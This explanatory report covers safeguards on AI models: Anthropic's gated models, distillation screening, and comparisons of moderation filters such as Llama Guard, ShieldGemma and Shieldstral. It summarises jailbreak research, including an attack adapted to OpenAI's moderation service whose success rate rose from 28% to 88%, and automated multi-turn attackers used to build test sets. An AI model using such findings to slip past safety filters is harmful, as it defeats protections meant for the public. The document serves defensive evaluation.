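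Anthropic has since expanded both programmes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current models on November 9. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity filters, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. This could help it notice a suspicious pattern that no single request reveals.

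Approval can fail if someone steals an approved account or an employee of a respectable laboratory misuses one. It also favours established organisations. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of American organisations, so a biologist at a small university elsewhere had to use a weaker model, even for harmless research.

The filters seem to reduce performance only slightly on many scientific tasks. On one test of scientific computer work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that triggered Fable's filters. The effect would be much larger for a virologist whose work falls entirely within the blocked area.

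#### Later outside tests

Outside tests of the Fable filters have concentrated on cybersecurity. Before the June launch, participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two organisations and automated attacks from Gray Swan, a security company. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak of the cybersecurity filters.

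These results can't replace a test of the biology filters, which cover different material and have a different boundary between allowed and blocked questions. The biology tests in the 5.1 announcement measured how much the model could help with a weapon, not how well the filter would block that help.

### What a blocked answer achieves when other models have no filter

A person whom Fable blocks can ask another model the same question, so the filter reduces the danger only to the extent that the other model's help is worse. In a hypothetical example, somebody has a 1% chance of making a weapon without AI and a 5% chance with an unfiltered frontier model. A perfect filter on the frontier model removes 3.5 percentage points of risk if the best unfiltered alternative raises the chance to 1.5%, but only half a point if that alternative raises it to 4.5%.

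Anthropic's case for strict filters depends on its models offering help that is unavailable elsewhere. Its tests found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If so, a filter is most valuable soon after a model's release and becomes less valuable as unfiltered models catch up. Its harm to legitimate users also falls, because they can use those models too. A company should therefore be more willing to relax a filter on an older model than on a new one.

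A filter can also slow down competitors, who can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, and then release the result without safeguards. Fable's classifiers screen for large-scale attempts to do this. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said it had already identified such attempts against Claude. Distilling a frontier model would spread its abilities to people Anthropic's filters could not reach, particularly if the copy could be downloaded.

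Passing a dangerous question from one Anthropic model to a weaker one helps only if the second model is much weaker or has good filters of its own. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. The test covers ordinary drug research, not weapons work, but the close scores suggest that the Opus models' own filters matter a great deal.

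Filters probably protect best against people with little expertise, who would struggle most to judge whether an unfiltered model's answer was right. Sharma and colleagues designed their tests around an amateur who needs reliable help with nearly every step. A government weapons programme employs experts who can recognise a wrong answer and do most of the work themselves. They might need help with only one difficult step, so an attack that gets a single question answered could be enough, even though it would count for little in a test for universal jailbreaks. Such a programme may also be able to train or modify its own models.

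## Moderation models compared

Anthropic builds its own filters for weapons instructions, but few app developers can do the same. Those who build on another company's model can attach a ready-made moderation model, which covers many kinds of harm. OpenAI offers one as a free online service, and Meta, Google and others publish theirs for anyone to download.

### From a list of categories to a verdict

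Most of these filters are language models further trained to judge content. Each time Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks a conversation, it receives a list of 14 hazard categories, the user's request and the chatbot's answer, if there is one. It then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that apply, according to *Llama Guard*, a guide from Mozilla.ai.

OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for every category, but some categories cover only text. Those categories get a score of 0 when a developer submits a picture without text, whatever the picture shows. OpenAI therefore tells developers to check which categories apply to images. An app that treats every 0 as a sign that a picture is safe could miss harmful ones.

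A fixed list of categories doesn't suit every app. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, point out that material suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental health platform. Their filter, from the French company Mistral, takes a yes-or-no question that the developer writes, such as "Does this content promote violence?", along with the text or picture. The model calculates a number for each possible answer and turns the two into a score:

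$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If $z_{\text{yes}}$ is 2 and $z_{\text{no}}$ is 1, the score is about 0.73, above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the filter flags the content. To stop the model from answering "yes" to anything unpleasant, its developers trained it on the same text paired with different questions. For example, a threat to burn down a house should get a "yes" for physical violence but a "no" for a different kind of harm.

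These are some of the main filters:

| Filter | Developer | Reads | Returns | Made for custom rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-moderation | OpenAI | Text and images | Score and flag for each category | No |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | Text (one version also reads images) | Safe or unsafe, with categories | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Text and images | Safe or unsafe, with categories | No |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Text | Score | Yes |
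| ShieldGemma 2 | Google | Images | Score | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Text | Safe, controversial or unsafe | No |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | Text and images | Safe or unsafe | Yes |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Text and images | Score | Yes |
| SingGuard | Ant Group | Text and images | Safe or unsafe, with the rule broken | Yes |

ShieldGemma's standard categories are sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). SingGuard can give a quick verdict or check the developer's rules one at a time. In its mixed mode, it does the slower rule-by-rule check only when its confidence in the first answer is low.

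### Ten attacks and six filters

Researchers often test jailbreaks on a model with no filter attached, which can make the attacks seem more dangerous than they would be in a finished product. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well filters detect such attacks. They collected 417 harmful requests in ten categories and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They used ten published attacks against seven models, including GPT-4o, though not every attack on every model. The attacks came from five families, based on optimisation, a second language model, disguised wording, code, and several turns of conversation.

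The researchers tested six filters:

- OpenAI's moderation service.
- Llama Guard.
- PromptGuard, a small Meta model that looks for signs of an attack.
- InjecGuard, a similar model whose developers tried to reduce false alarms.
- GradSafe, which examines a language model's internal calculations and can check only requests.
- o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which the researchers simply asked whether the text was harmful.

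#### Checking the request and the answer

Averaging the published results for the nine attacks on Mistral-7B, a small open model, shows what each check contributed.

| Filter | Requests flagged | Answers flagged | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service | 59% | 48% | 30% |
| Llama Guard | 79% | 67% | 11% |

With a filter on requests alone, OpenAI's service would have missed 41% of the attempts and Llama Guard 21%. Checking the answers as well reduced these figures to 30% and 11%. Checking answers matters most when an attack hides the purpose of the request. In one attack on GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's service flagged 1% of the requests but 53% of the answers.

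The "neither flagged" column overstates the danger, because it includes attempts that got past the filter but didn't get a harmful answer from the model. For the same reason, an unflagged answer is not necessarily a filter error.

#### Why "at least one filter" is a weak result

Xin and colleagues found that nearly every attack they tested could be detected by at least one filter, but a product's protection depends on which filter it uses. In the attack on GPT-4 Turbo, o3 missed only 1% of attempts, while Llama Guard missed 21%, OpenAI's service missed 47%, and GradSafe missed all of them.

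A filter can also detect every attack by flagging everything. The researchers tested the filters on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, without jailbreaks:

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged nearly every attack, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its high detection rate is little evidence that it can recognise attacks. o3 is a more useful detector, but it flagged one harmless request in seven. It also took about seven seconds and cost almost a cent per exchange.

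A product could run several filters and block whatever any of them flags. Even without PromptGuard, the other five would block about 36% of these harmless requests if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes probably overlap, which would lower the figure, but not below the 14% that o3 blocks on its own.

These rates are probably much higher than ordinary users would experience, because the harmless requests were deliberately close to harmful ones. One asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved over recent decades, and another for a poem about the Holocaust, though a history student could reasonably ask for either.

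#### Attackers who expect a filter

The ten attacks were not designed to get past these particular filters. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues adapted one of them to take OpenAI's service into account. Its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without the filter. The average number of rounds per attempt rose only from 2.0 to 3.4.

The researchers conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort a jailbreak takes, but for this attack the increase was small. The experiment covered only one attack, one filter and one small model, but it gives good reason to doubt that the high detection rates in the main test would last once attackers adapted.

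### Conversations with several turns and pictures

A harmful purpose is harder to detect when a user spreads it over several messages and pictures. In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a test of 330 conversations with multiple messages and pictures. To create the unsafe ones, they used an automated attacker that tried to get harmful answers from GPT-4o and an open Qwen model. The safe conversations came mostly from an existing collection. The researchers judged the user's side unsafe in 170 conversations and the assistant's side unsafe in 129.

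They compared filters by recall and by F1, the score that combines recall with precision. Llama Guard 4 flagged the assistant's side in 27 conversations and was right about 22 of them, so its precision was 81.5%. Since 129 were unsafe, its recall was 17.1%. The F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.815 \times 0.171}{0.815 + 0.171} \approx 0.28$$

or about 28%. A simple average of precision and recall would be 49%, which would hide how much the filter missed.

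| Filter or model | Recall, user | F1, user | Recall, assistant | F1, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service | – | – | 23.3% | 35.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.6% | 14.2% | 17.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 61.5% | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 64.0% | 48.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.6% | 75.5% | 64.3% | 77.9% |
| LLaVAShield | 91.8% | 95.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% |

OpenAI's service accepted only one image per check, so the researchers used it only on the assistant's side. The general-purpose models did much better than the two established filters but still missed at least a third of the unsafe material.

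LLaVAShield, the researchers' own filter, had a large advantage because they trained it on conversations made the same way as those in the test. The safe conversations also seem to have been easy to recognise, since almost every model that flagged any user's side of a conversation was right every time. Precision would probably be lower in a real app, where harmless users also discuss weapons, drugs and illness.

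Results from other tests are lower. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran LLaVAShield on seven outside tasks that used images alone or with requests or answers. Its average F1 was 68.6%, compared with 75.6% for GuardReasoner-VL, a smaller filter, and 45.1% for Llama Guard 4.

### Pictures alone

*SingGuard* (2026) compares filters on six sets of pictures without accompanying text. These are some of the F1 scores:

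| Filter or model | Average | Weapons | Hateful memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard (4 billion parameters) | 91.4% | 97.7% | 85.0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 85.7% | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.1% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 70.8% | 76.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.0% | 66.3% | 67.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 47.0% | 0.3% | 65.0% |

Llama Guard 3 Vision detected almost no weapons, but the test was a poor match for the filter's purpose. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* describes it as optimised for prompts that combine text and images. Memes are difficult for filters because their meaning depends on the words, the picture and which group the joke is about. The comparison doesn't report results for AI-generated pictures separately, so it is only a rough guide to which filter would work best on an image generator's output.

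SingGuard, Shieldstral and SafeAtlas Guard, the filter from *SafeAtlas-VL*, all came out in the summer of 2026. Each had the best average on images in its own developers' comparison, and none of those comparisons included either of the other two. The individual measurements seem reliable, since three research groups ran Llama Guard 4 on the VLGuard test and all got an F1 of 64% or 65%. But developers choose which tests to include, and a filter's score can vary widely between tests. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 97% on one set of text requests and 18% on one set of pictures.

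### What the tests leave out

#### Other languages

Of the 16 public benchmarks that Calvi and colleagues used for Shieldstral, 14 were only in English. Developers also train filters on other languages. Llama Guard 3 covers eight languages. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that the company's current service is more accurate than the previous one, especially outside English, but that comparison doesn't show how well the service works in a particular language, such as Swahili.

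*SingGuard* reports that GPT-5.1 caught only 45% of the harmful prompts in RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in 28 languages. When it did flag something, it was right 97% of the time.

#### Context and changing rules

Some content is harmful only in context, so a test that scores each message separately can't measure whether a filter recognises it. A filter can also miss the danger even when it has the context, as Llama Guard 4 did in the study of photo locations.

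Custom rules can supply some of the missing context, but filters don't always follow them. In one test, *SingGuard* varied the rules so that the same content could be allowed under one set and forbidden under another. Its filter decided correctly 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B.

#### Real traffic

Most test sets contain far more harmful material than an ordinary app receives. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used real posts from the social network Bluesky. They labelled 1,000 random posts by hand and found that 2.7% broke the site's rules. They also labelled 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderators had already flagged, of which 83.7% broke the rules. These are the results when each model received Bluesky's policy:

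| Filter or model | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 16% | 50% | 24% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30% | 83% | 44% | 92% |
| Shieldstral | 7% | 96% | 13% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 60% | 92% |

Shieldstral's F1 score fell from 91% on the flagged posts to 13% on the random posts, about a third of which it flagged. A program that flagged every post would also have scored 91% on the flagged posts, because 83.7% of them broke the rules.

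*Omni-UBench* (2026) found the same problem in a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The model scored 80.3 for safety but had the worst score for usefulness, 34.5, because it labelled so many harmless requests as harmful.

The Bluesky results are only a rough guide to how the filters would perform in a chatbot, because social media posts differ from chatbot answers. The recall figures are also uncertain, because the random sample contained only about 27 posts that broke the rules. The evidence of false alarms is stronger. A set of 1,000 posts from organisations such as news outlets and universities contained none that broke Bluesky's rules, but Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of them using its own categories and still flagged 4.5% using Bluesky's policy.

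Llama Guard 4 also did worse than Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model Meta made it from. Majumdar and colleagues think that training it on a fixed set of categories made it harder to adapt to another policy. The best model in the test, Gemini 3.5, is much more expensive to run. Using it to check the 4,000 posts in the full study cost up to $49. At that rate, checking the 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected from Bluesky between March and December 2025 would cost about $14 million.
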